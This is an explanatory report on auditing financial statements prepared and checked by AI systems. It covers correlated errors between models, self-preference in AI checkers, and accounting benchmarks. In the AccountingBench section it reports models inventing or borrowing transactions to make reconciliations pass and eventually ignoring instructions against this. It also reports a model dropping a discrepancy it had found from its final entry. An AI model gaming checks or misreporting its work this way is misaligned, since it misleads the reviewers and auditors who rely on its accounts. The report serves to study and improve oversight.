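# Human oversight of AI-generated financial statements checked by other AI systems

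## How accounts are prepared, audited and reviewed, and where AI enters

A company's financial statements show what it earned, owns and owes. The company's accountants prepare them, an outside audit firm examines them, and a partner of that firm signs an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. Artificial intelligence now does part of the work at both the company and the audit firm. An AI preparer records transactions, closes the books or drafts the statements for the company. An AI checker, which may be a different system or the same model in a second role, tests or reviews the preparer's work. A human reviewer, an accountant or auditor, then decides whether to accept the result.

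Oversight here means that the human reviewer can still tell sound accounts from unsound ones and does more than approve them. Whether people can do that depends on how figures get into the accounts and how auditors examined them before AI was used.

### From a contract to a line in the accounts

Suppose an equipment maker sells a machine with two years of maintenance for £120,000. It delivers the machine and invoices the full price on 1 December, and its financial year ends on 31 December. The customer owes the full price, but the company has not yet earned all of it. If £96,000 of the price is for the machine and £24,000 is for the maintenance, the company can count £96,000 as revenue on delivery and then £1,000 for each month of service. Revenue from this contract for the year is £97,000. The other £23,000 is a liability, because the company still owes the customer 23 months of maintenance.

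A bookkeeper enters the sale as a journal entry, a dated record of which accounts change and by how much: £120,000 to amounts owed by customers, £96,000 to revenue and £24,000 to the liability. At the month-end close, staff match the entries with bank statements and delivery records (a reconciliation), post adjustments such as the first £1,000 of maintenance, and explain to managers why the totals changed. December's figures are then added to those of the other eleven months, and the contract's revenue appears in the financial statements only as part of a single revenue line.

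If the bookkeeper had counted the whole £120,000 as revenue, reported revenue would be £23,000 too high. This is a misstatement, a difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require. It is an error if the bookkeeper misread the contract, and fraud if a sales director inflated the figure to earn a bonus. A misstatement is material when it is large or important enough to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. For a company with £2 million of profit, £23,000 is probably not material, but the same mistake on forty identical contracts adds up to £920,000, nearly half the profit. Auditors therefore have to consider misstatements together as well as individually, which matters much more once software applies the same reading of a clause to every contract on file.

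### What the auditor takes responsibility for

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of listed companies. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the standard on an auditor's general duties, management is responsible for preparing the financial statements and for their content, and the auditor is responsible for expressing an opinion on them. So the equipment maker is responsible for its £97,000 figure whether a clerk or an AI prepared it. The auditor must be independent of the company, must not assume that its managers are either honest or dishonest, and must not accept less than persuasive evidence.

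The opinion offers reasonable assurance. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, describes this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, reached when an auditor judges that the evidence is sufficient. Auditors achieve this by lowering audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts. In the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020)* (2020), audit risk depends on the risk that the accounts contain a material misstatement and on detection risk, the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it. Textbooks often express audit risk as the product of these two risks. If revenue had a 30% chance of being materially wrong and the auditor's tests would miss one such misstatement in ten, the audit risk for revenue would be 3%. Auditors don't measure these risks so exactly in practice, but the formula helps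 show where AI enters. An AI preparer changes the risk of material misstatement, and an AI checker changes detection risk.

Audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to reach conclusions. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220 (Revised July 2021)* (2021), which governs quality within an audit, lists the usual ways to get it: inspection, observation, confirmation, recalculation, reperformance, analytical procedures and inquiry. For the machine sale, an auditor might inspect the signed contract and the delivery note, ask the customer to confirm its debt, recalculate the split between machine and maintenance, compare this December with earlier ones, and ask the sales staff about side agreements.

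The PCAOB (2025) explains that, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors must evaluate the reliability of outside information that the company provides electronically. This includes understanding where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. An ordinary example is a customer's purchase order that reaches the auditor through the company's own software.

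For each test, the auditor records the procedure, the evidence and the conclusion in a workpaper. Everyone more senior relies on these workpapers.

### Who reviews whom

Titles vary between firms, but the ranks in an audit usually look like this.

| Role | Usual work on the revenue figure | Main reading |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | Compares chosen invoices with contracts, delivery notes and receipts; writes the workpaper | Source documents |
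| Senior | Runs the revenue tests day to day; reviews the junior's work | Workpapers, and source documents where something looks odd |
| Manager | Reviews the revenue section as a whole and its harder judgements | Workpapers and summaries |
| Engagement partner | Decides whether the evidence supports the opinion; signs it | The statements, and the record of significant judgements |
| Quality reviewer, often a second partner | Challenges the team's significant judgements before the partner dates the report | Selected documentation, and discussion with the team |

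Audit teams work on the principle that more experienced people direct and review the work of less experienced people. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, reviewers evaluate whether a team member did the work and documented it, whether the procedure met its objective, and whether the results support the conclusion. The engagement partner may delegate much of this reviewing but remains responsible. The FRC states that the partner need not review all the documentation but must review the parts covering significant matters and judgements.

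Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, a quality reviewer from outside the team evaluates its significant judgements by talking to its members and reviewing documentation. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, or AICPA, cautions that such a review is not meant to establish whether the whole audit complied with professional standards. If no one saw the £23,000 error as a matter of difficult judgement, the quality reviewer has little chance of finding it.

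Most people in this hierarchy read about the maintenance contract but never see it. This was true long before AI, and it was tolerable partly because someone at the bottom had read the contract and a senior could easily ask them about it. Reviewers also adjust to the person, looking harder at the work of a new joiner than at that of someone who tested the same system last year, and the FRC's standard expects them to.

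### The same route with AI on both sides

KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024), a guide for people who run and oversee corporate accounting, lists uses for AI at most stages of processing a company's revenue. AI tools find the relevant data in invoices, purchase orders and cash receipts, and match the documents. They can flag exceptions (items that do not fit) and often resolve them with no person involved. Goel (2026), in *AI is Co-Writing End-of-Month Financial Reporting. Here's What that Means for Auditors*, describes systems that classify transactions, generate journal entries, perform reconciliations and draft explanations of why figures changed. He runs a company that sells software for this work, so his account is more useful for showing which tasks the software does than how well it does them.

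KPMG distinguishes automation, which follows programmed rules, from AI, which draws on patterns in data. Posting £1,000 of maintenance revenue each month needs only a rule, but deciding whether the contract contains two separate promises, and how to split the price between them, takes interpretation, which an AI preparer can get wrong.

On the audit side, the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) contains a worked example in which a hypothetical firm uses AI to choose revenue contracts for testing:

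1. Software splits every contract into indexed passages, so that later output can cite them.
2. A large language model, a system trained to process and produce text, extracts content that may signal risk. Some signals are plain, such as a refund clause or an unusually long term.
3. Other signals need evaluation, for instance whether the goods and services in a contract are distinct from one another. The model assesses each under its own instructions.
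4. A calculator turns the signals into a risk score for each contract.
5. Auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold, and can see which signals put them there.

The firm in the example does not ask anyone to review the scoring contract by contract. Auditors consider whether the overall result fits their understanding of the company, and they watch for signs during testing that the tool has sorted contracts badly. The designers also instruct the model to pass a question to a person when it is uncertain. That last safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the FRC warns that language models can produce confident text when they are wrong. If the model misjudges the maintenance clause and does not flag any uncertainty, the contract may score low, and then possibly no one at the audit firm reads it, including the junior who once would have. For that contract, the firm relies instead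 on tests it ran before releasing the tool.

A company may also run an AI checker over its own books before the audit begins, and an audit firm may use one model to check a workpaper drafted by another. Neither arrangement replaces the independent audit.

### One prompt or many steps

The FRC distinguishes between plain generative tools and agents, and the contract tool lies between the two. With a plain generative tool, a person enters a prompt, such as "Summarise this contract", and can review the answer before asking for anything else. An agent receives a goal, such as testing December revenue, and pursues it over many steps, with some freedom over how to proceed. It might find the contracts, retrieve the delivery notes, recalculate the revenue and draft the workpaper. People oversee an agent at control points, defined moments when it must stop for someone to review, authorise or redirect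 it.

The number of steps changes what can go wrong. The FRC describes small errors growing as components pass them on, and information losing its meaning even when every component works as designed. The original goal can also drift as the system compresses earlier instructions to fit the limited amount of text it can process at once. For example, if an agent's first summary of a contract leaves out the words "subject to customer acceptance", every later calculation may be correct, but the company could still book the revenue a month early. A person who reviews only the finished workpaper would see the correct calculations but not the missing condition.

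### What reaches the human reviewer

The human reviewer at the end of this process typically has some mixture of flagged items, summaries, draft conclusions and citations. A flag draws the reviewer's attention to one contract and away from the unflagged ones. A summary reduces how much they have to read. A draft conclusion gives them something to agree with before they have thought about the question. The FRC's auditing standard lists anchoring on an initial piece of information as a bias that impairs scepticism.

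Citations are the most useful of the four, because the reviewer can check whether the cited passage supports the claim. They help much less with omissions, since no citation leads to a clause that the summary never mentioned. This is presumably why, in another of the FRC's worked examples, auditors read a company's board minutes themselves even though an AI tool has summarised and cited them. The hypothetical firm in that example doubts that current models are consistent enough for auditors to skip the reading.

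Accurate output can also mislead. The FRC imagines a tool that looks for leases in a set of contracts and summarises the leases correctly. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the entire contracts, and so never looks for other obligations that the company should have recorded.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it enough. The FRC notes that it can persist even when a person's own reasoning or contradictory information casts doubt on the output.

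Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. An auditor prone to it might dismiss an AI system's correct flag on the maintenance contract but pursue the same flag if a colleague raised it.

Telling reviewers to distrust AI may make them rely on it less but also lead them to reject output that is correct. They need a way to check whether each output is right.

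### Three conditions for judging the work

Those means are access to the underlying evidence, the competence to form an independent view, and the time to do so. Having all three doesn't guarantee good judgment, but a reviewer who lacks even one is mostly trusting the tool, regardless of what they state in the sign-off.

Access means that the reviewer can open the contract, the delivery note and the customer's confirmation instead of relying on an AI system's account of them. It depends on traceability, the ability to follow a figure back to its source documents and processing steps. Goel argues that the trail should also include the logic the system applied and any changes people made to its results. The FRC's auditing standard treats difficulty in obtaining records as a threat to scepticism, because teams then drift towards evidence that is easier to obtain. An AI system's summary is easier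 to obtain than most evidence because it is already on the screen.

The FRC's AI guidance calls for reviewers competent to identify potential deficiencies in the output, and suggests that they may form their own view of some or all of it for comparison. In the machine sale, that means being able to work out the £97,000 from the contract without first seeing the draft, which takes knowledge of the revenue rules, the company and the tool's known weaknesses. The PCAOB lists supervised experience as one way auditors become competent, and reading contracts as a junior has been a good part of that experience. The FRC mentions the erosion of human expertise as a risk of using AI but concentrates on the quality of individual audits, although the erosion may prove the larger problem over a decade.

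The FRC's auditing standard requires the engagement partner to determine that the team has sufficient time, and warns that tight deadlines affect reviewers as well as the people they review. Suppose the equipment maker has 4,000 contracts and a careful reading takes five minutes, so reading them all would take about 333 hours. If an AI checker flags 200, the reading falls to about 17 hours, which is a real gain provided the checker flagged the right ones. But if the manager then allows only ten hours, the reviewer has three minutes for each contract instead of five, with a draft conclusion already written.

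## What a second AI check adds in theory, and what it leaves for the human

An AI checker that narrows 4,000 contracts down to 200 saves time only if it flags the right ones. That depends on how accurate it is and on whether it makes mistakes on the same contracts as the AI preparer. If both systems make the same mistake, known as a shared error, the check does not reveal it, and a reviewer who checks only the flagged contracts will miss it.

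### Two checks on a thousand entries

In theory, a second check reduces unnoticed errors because the preparer's error rate is multiplied by the checker's miss rate. If the preparer gets 2% of entries wrong and the checker misses 10% of those errors, 0.2% of entries are wrong and unnoticed. But the 10% has to be the checker's miss rate on the errors that this preparer makes. A miss rate from a general test can be used instead only if the two systems' errors are independent, meaning that whatever led the preparer to misread an entry does not make the checker more likely to misread it.

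In an invented example, an AI preparer records 1,000 entries and gets 20 wrong. An AI checker catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct entries. The middle column below assumes that the two systems' errors are independent. The right-hand column assumes that the checker shares half of the preparer's errors and so cannot detect them, but catches 90% of the other ten.

| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
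|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 18 | 9 |
| Correct entries flagged | 49 | 49 |
| All flags | 67 | 58 |
| Errors left among unflagged entries | 2 of 933 | 11 of 942 |
| Chance that a random sample of 60 unflagged entries contains an error | about 12% | about 52% |

When errors are shared, more than five times as many mistakes get through, but the list of flags is shorter, which looks like good news to the reviewer. A preparer that made only ten errors, none of them shared, would lead to almost the same list, with nine real errors and 49 or 50 false alarms. The reviewer can't tell from the flags alone which of these two preparers the company has.

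Sampling the unflagged entries can help, but a sample of 60 is small. If the reviewer initially considers the table's two columns equally likely, a clean sample of 60 should lower the probability of the right-hand column only to about 36%. Finding an error is more informative, because errors shared by both systems probably recur in similar entries. If both systems misinterpreted a maintenance clause, the reviewer can search for every other contract that contains it.

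If a fraction *s* of the preparer's errors are shared by the checker, and the checker misses a fraction *m* of the others, it misses *s* + (1 − *s*)*m* of them all. With half shared and a 10% miss rate on the rest, the checker misses 55%, or 11 errors out of 20. Another checker with the same blind spot would only cut those 11 to about 10. If no errors were shared, the first checker would miss 2 of the 20, and a second independent checker would cut that to an average of 0.2.

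### How often models make the same mistake

The figure of one half in that example is made up, and the research doesn't provide a real one for ledgers. But researchers have measured shared mistakes on exam questions, forecasts, estimates and code, and those results at least show whether it is reasonable to assume independence.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the published answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time in the smaller group, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In the larger group the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when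 they came from different developers. On questions about Colombian law, which are closer to the work of applying accounting rules, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among failing models.

AI models' errors are also correlated when the answers are numerical. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.83 for rough estimates by 15 small models, or between 0.60 and 0.69 on measures that extreme answers distort less. In that test, errors were not noticeably more alike between models of the same family than between models of different families. Buying the checker from a different vendor may therefore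 achieve less than the multiple-choice results suggest.

Raw agreement can mislead, since two good models will agree a lot simply by both being right. If each is right 90% of the time, independently, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that removes this effect:

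similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of zero means two models are no more alike than their accuracy would predict. The measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigned to each option. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers.

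Companies still have reason to prefer better models. Suppose better systems halve the errors in the example from 20 to 10, but eight of those ten are now shared. About eight errors get through, which is still fewer than 11. The accounts have improved, but the check now catches a smaller share of the errors, so a firm that judged it by its old catch rate would overestimate its protection.

The studies so far mostly compare models in pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model in a pool fails on the same problem. All 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed together on 5.2% of a set of open-ended mathematics problems. A group of 18 failed together on 7.9% of hard programming problems. On graduate science questions, the rate was 12.7% when the models had to write their own answers and close to zero when the same questions were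 multiple choice.

Chen attributes this to problems that every model fails. If a fraction π of problems are of this kind, and each of *m* models fails independently at rate *a* on the rest, the chance that all of them fail is π + (1 − π)*a*<sup>*m*</sup>. Adding models shrinks only the second term. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal π, and on the mathematics problems all the models failed together about 2.5 times as often as the pairwise figures implied. The counts are small (17 mathematics problems, five programming problems and ten science questions), and the paper is a single-author company preprint. Still, the difference between written and multiple-choice answers matters for accounts, because a bookkeeper deciding how to treat a contract isn't given a list of options.

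### Whether a model favours its own work

A firm may use one copy of a model to draft a workpaper and another to check it. The checking copy may be lenient towards the model's own output, a tendency researchers call self-preference.

The leniency seems to extend to similar models. When Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers without an answer key, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

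Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that much of the self-preference reported in earlier studies is really self-preference. A model that couldn't answer a question will often be a poor judge of answers to it, whoever wrote them. To test this, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured how much less often the judge voted for it. On average, the judge's general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. The effect didn't vanish everywhere; for one Gemma model, it fell from 43.5% to 22.9%.

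Two medical studies suggest that AI models have some bias toward their own answers that other explanations don't account for. *Verification Mirage* (2026) uses only answers already known to be wrong, hides who produced them, and adjusts for how readily the checkers accept each model's errors. Every checker was still more likely to accept its own mistakes. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even without knowing whose it was. Revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, and removing the marking criteria did not weaken it.

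For an audit firm, which of the two explanations is right affects whether using a different model would help. A different model may catch an error that the first model passed because the error was its own, but if the first model passed it because the question is hard, the other may find it just as hard. Hiding authorship looks unpromising in either case.

### Errors that arise between the systems

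Two quite different models can also share an error because of how they are connected. The FRC calls the dangers of joining components "combination risk", and it distinguishes amplification, information distortion and interface risk. It is describing the parts of a single audit tool, but the same kinds of connection exist between a company's AI preparer and an AI checker.

In amplification, a small error grows as later components, or the same component on another pass, process it. Suppose the preparer wrongly treats one maintenance clause as part of the machine sale, and the company's system stores that entry as a precedent. Forty contracts later, the checker compares new entries with the precedents and flags the correct entry as unusual.

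Information can be distorted even when no component malfunctions. Suppose a contract lets the customer return a machine within 60 days if it fails a test on site. A summary shortens this to "standard acceptance terms", and a risk memo written from the summary then reports no unusual terms. Each step roughly followed its prompt, but the memo leaves out the customer's right to return the machine.

Interface risk covers failures of communication, such as a file arriving incomplete or two components interpreting the same field differently. If the preparer leaves a field blank to mean "not tested" and the checker takes blank to mean "no exceptions", the reviewer sees a clean result for a test that was never run.

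The FRC's remedies include reviewing early, removing unnecessary steps, fixing the format in which components exchange information, and recording the goal and important intermediate results. It also notes that a component assigned to catch these problems has itself failed if it misses them. Adding a checker therefore moves some of the risk into the checker. A simpler protection is to give the checker the contract instead of the preparer's summary. The checker may still misread the acceptance condition, but it will have the full text of it.

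### The same model with a different job

The FRC says that even the same model can usefully review its own work if the prompt gives it different priorities and objectives. The evidence for this is decent, particularly for omissions, which are hard for a human reviewer to spot from a summary. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for flaws in written chains of reasoning. They detected 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one that set out the kinds of error to look for, while false alarms stayed at 20%. The prompt made little difference to how well they detected contradictions and invented facts.

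*VeriHarness* (2026) gives plausible reasons why a model can improve on its own work. The checking copy has a narrower task and can concentrate on one claim. It can compare several drafts and investigate where they differ. It can look up a source or redo a calculation for a specific figure. It can also follow checklists people wrote based on past failures.

But a stricter prompt can also produce many false alarms. When the prompt in *Critical or Compliant?* specifically targeted omissions, detection reached 90% but false alarms rose to 50%. At that rate, the checker in the invented ledger would flag 490 correct entries. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports the same problem with small models, which found most errors under specialised prompts but also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair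 Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer but produced no significant gain in accuracy, because it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family.

Starting the check in a new session, without the conversation that produced the work, is an easy precaution. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) documents models failing to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the errors appear to be someone else's. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, which counts as a model's "own" errors only those it had already left uncorrected. Song's preprint *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues for new sessions on these grounds, but the benefit looks small. Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reanalyzed the data and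 found that review in a new session scored 28.6% and review in the original session 27.1% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Giving the same model a new role or prompt for the review helps when the model could have gotten the entry right but made a slip, such as dropping a condition or overlooking a page. It won't help much if the model applies the wrong rule for when maintenance counts as a separate promise, because it will apply the same rule in the review. The prompt could state the correct rule, but someone would have to foresee that the model needed it.

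### A different model

The FRC also suggests combining different models, because they may have different capabilities and biases. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. If 80% of a model's answers are right, and 90% of those the checker accepts are right, the gain is ten percentage points. Models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker in a different family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

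The checker also has to be good enough to catch the preparer's errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025) pairs 15 checkers with 15 models that produce answers, and finds that stronger producers' errors are harder to detect. Strong models contradict themselves in obvious ways less often than weak ones do. A company that upgrades its preparer may therefore weaken the audit firm's check, even if the audit firm changes nothing.

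Song's experiment is the nearest of these to an accountant's review of a document. It used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model, with 150 seeded errors, which researchers plant to see whether a reviewer finds them. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model in a new session plus one by a different model found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten unfound. This mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A lightweight outside model did no better than same-model review. The percentages need caution because Song works alone, the paper has had no peer review, and the records for the same-model reviews contain none of the model's original output.

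How a firm combines the models also matters, because a majority vote is often less accurate than the best single model. Chen tried every group of three from a pool of 15 models. On the harder questions, a vote scored on average about ten percentage points below the group's best member, because weaker models outvoted the strong one. But among models of similar quality, a mixed group scored about 2.7 points higher than repeated answers from the best model. In the Colombian law test, a vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

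But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of those 15 models had the right answer. A vote discards that answer when too few models give it, whereas a reviewer could treat any disagreement as a reason to check the contract. Flagging disagreements is a better use of a second model, although each extra model also raises some mistaken objections. It also doesn't flag cases where all the models agree on the wrong treatment.

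Changing the method of checking may help more than changing the vendor. *Theoria* (2026) compares a step-by-step checker with two that judge a solution as a whole. Overlap between the methods' failures ranged from 0.14 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical failures), and all three failed on only two of 15 troublesome problems. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports a smaller effect from a milder change. Models translated programming tasks into formal logic, and using two formal languages instead of one reduced matching errors from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

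For the equipment maker, a different method could start from the service department's list of machines under maintenance. The checker would multiply the months left on each agreement by £1,000 to get the total liability the accounts should show. If the preparer has counted whole contracts as revenue, the liability in the books will be too low, and the checker can detect this without interpreting the contracts.

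### Evidence from outside the company

Unlike most of these experiments, an audit tests the company's claims against evidence from people who had no part in preparing the accounts. Suppose both AI systems misread a £61,000 balance on a blurred bank statement as £67,000. If the auditor asks the bank for the balance, the bank's reply will expose the error, however many models agreed on the wrong figure. For legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly recommends better models or grounding answers in sources over consensus among models.

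This is the strongest of the three replies when the dispute is about a fact that an outsider knows, but it is much weaker on accounting treatment. In the machine sale, the customer owes £120,000 whether the company has correctly recorded £97,000 of revenue or wrongly recorded all £120,000. The customer can therefore truthfully confirm the debt without revealing the £23,000 misstatement. To find it, the auditor needs the contract and an understanding of the revenue rules.

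The evidence also has to stay independent until it reaches the reviewer. If an AI checker chooses which balances to confirm, an error it shares with the AI that prepared the statements can lead it to skip the misstated ones. If an AI system then reads the bank's letter and reports that it matches the books, the auditor is again relying on a model's reading. Ordinary software can reliably compare two typed figures, but somebody has to make sure they are the right figures.

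Blount (2026) describes the same limit for a different method in *Auditing an AI Report and Verifying its Inferences*, which discusses financial reports for people who lend securities. He proposes expressing each important conclusion in formal logic so that a machine can prove whether it follows from its premises. He accepts that such a proof can't establish that the underlying observation was recorded correctly, so a conclusion validly derived from the incorrect £67,000 balance would still be wrong.

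### The reviewer's hours

Under all three replies, a person must still settle disagreements between models, judge accounting treatments and confirm that outside evidence is genuine. Blount points out that an AI system can produce a report in minutes, while a responsible review takes hours or days. He expects that as chains of inference get longer, reviewers may begin to check only a sample of the links.

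Suppose each entry in the invented ledger takes five minutes to check properly. When half the errors are shared, the 58 flagged entries take nearly five hours and the sample of 60 unflagged entries takes another five. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 11 hidden errors, the reviewer would need to sample about 225 unflagged entries, which would take almost 19 hours on top of the time spent on the flagged ones.

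If the manager allows six hours in total, the reviewer will probably deal with the flags first, because each one needs an answer on file. That leaves time for about 14 unflagged entries, so the chance of coming across a hidden error falls from 52% to about 15%.

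## Tests of AI systems that keep books and look for misstatements

The reviewer's odds in that ledger depended on two made-up numbers, the preparer's error rate and the checker's miss rate. Researchers and software companies have tried to measure both rates on accounting work, mostly in separate tests. The tests of preparers are newer and more realistic than the tests of checkers, so we know more about how AI systems make bookkeeping errors than about how often a second system would catch them.

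### A year of closing one company's books

In July 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test in which language models closed the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, month by month for a year. Penrose compared the models' work with that of a certified public accountant. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, according to findings quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Over the following months, the balances drifted more than 15% from the accountant's, a difference of about half a million dollars.

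Members of the Penrose team said in a forum discussion that each model had the company's list of accounts, eight months of earlier entries to imitate, the transaction records, and tools for querying the data and running code. The team cleared the model's context every month but let it look up its past decisions, so losing track of a very long conversation doesn't fully explain the decline.

Starting balances seem to have mattered more. The first month began with accurate balances, which made discrepancies easier to trace. In later months, the opening balance a model had for a bank account could differ from the bank's statement by more than $100,000. The model then tended to do nothing, or to make a first pass without removing duplicates, and the next month started with even less accurate balances. Someone reviewing the September close might be looking at the effects of a mistake from March.

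In *AI In Accounting*, an accounting firm's summary of the test, Lee adds that some models couldn't close the books for even one month. Models also tended to fall back on cash accounting, which counts revenue when the money arrives. On that basis, the equipment maker would count all £120,000 as revenue on the day its customer paid.

### What the models did when an account would not reconcile

The models had to reconcile the ledger with outside statements each month. Small gaps were acceptable if pending transactions, such as a card payment on its way to the bank, explained them.

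Some models passed this check by cheating. Penrose's report, as quoted by forum members, describes models "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up". In one log, an agent having trouble with plus and minus signs wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Penrose had told the models not to do this. According to frontpage's copy of the discussion, the instruction reduced the behaviour at first, but the models eventually ignored it. According to the report, Claude and Grok kept trying until they found a way past the checks.

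Penrose wrote that a human accountant would never behave like this. Some forum members disagreed, and bookkeepers do have a name, a plug, for an entry made only to close a gap. But a senior who suspects a plug can ask the bookkeeper about it. A model's plug may look like any other entry, and the reviewer sees that the reconciliation passed even though the account has an unexplained discrepancy.

These results all come from one company's books. Penrose ran each model three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy, so typical results were probably worse than the published ones. The models are also more than a year old, so AccountingBench is better evidence of how AI preparers can go wrong than of how often they do now.

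### Newer models on difficult bookkeeping

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 160 tasks at ten fictional companies. Each company is frozen at a month-end close and has its own accounting system, spreadsheets and PDFs. Accountants wrote the tasks and an average of 13.7 marking criteria for each. An AI judge marked the models' work. In a trial, it agreed with expert markers on 97.1% of criteria.

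Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Each model attempted every task eight times, and no model got 58% of the tasks entirely right on any attempt. No single model got more than 21.5% of tasks entirely right at least once, or more than 2.6% entirely right on all eight attempts. This inconsistency is a problem for reviewers, who would like to rely on a system that did the same reconciliation correctly last month.

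Models should do better than this on an ordinary month's bookkeeping, because the researchers deliberately chose material on which three earlier models had scored badly. They also left out any task that required a person's involvement, so the models could not ask questions as a sensible junior accountant would.

Reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of the three best models' failures, depending on the model, and none of the 74 failures came from misusing a tool. Typically the model found the right documents and then applied the wrong basis or source. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 of restricted money. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes another pattern, in which a model identifies a discrepancy and then omits or contradicts the finding in its final journal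 entry. A reviewer who sees the problem in the agent's notes could easily assume that the entry deals with it.

Spending limits also affect accuracy. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2% with $50. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2% with $1 and gained less than five points with $50. A company that caps spending on its AI preparer may therefore raise its error rate without changing the model, and an auditor who asks only which model the company uses would miss this.

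Models also struggled on two other benchmarks, which have different weaknesses. *Finch* uses 172 workflows reconstructed from real email threads and successive versions of spreadsheets. GPT 5.1 Pro, which predates most of the models above, passed 38.4% of the workflows.

In *FinBalance* (2026), a model receives the invoices, contracts and other documents of a synthetic business, mixed with plausible decoys. It has to produce journal entries that cite their supporting documents, then a balance sheet, and flag any inconsistencies. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* reports low accuracy on the balance sheets and significant gaps between the balance sheet a model presented and the one its own entries add up to. Ordinary software can catch these gaps by adding up the entries again, so a company's human reviewers should not have to find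 them. But someone has to run the calculation, because the drafted balance sheet may look normal.

### Scores from companies that sell accounting software

DualEntry and Digits both sell accounting software and publish tests of general-purpose models. Each company benefits if readers conclude that general-purpose models aren't good enough without a product like its own.

DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* describes the company's test, which has 101 questions in eight categories, including transaction classification, journal entries, bank reconciliation and the month-end close. Each category has 12 or 13 questions, and a model's score is the percentage of tasks it completes correctly. The top score in that round of testing was 66.0%. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports a top score of 77.3% in another round, and DualEntry's *The 2026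 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) gives 79.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. In DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026), a Grok model leads and misses roughly one task in six.

The test has 101 questions, so each is worth about one percentage point. Claude Opus 4.7's 79.2% is 80 correct answers, and the 80.2% that DualEntry reports for the older Opus 4.6 is 81. The margin of error for a score near 80% is about plus or minus eight points, so the order of the leading models means little. The rise from 66% to about 83% is large enough to take more seriously.

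Digits tests a single step, choosing the right account for a transaction. This can be difficult because payments to the same taxi company may belong in different accounts, depending on which account the money came from. Public Accountant describes an earlier test in which Digits ran 19 models on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses, and no general-purpose model scored above 70%. Digits has since claimed 97.8% for its own system and 87% for the best setup using a general-purpose model. The elaborate workflows it built around general-purpose models were 5 to 22 times slower than a plain prompt.

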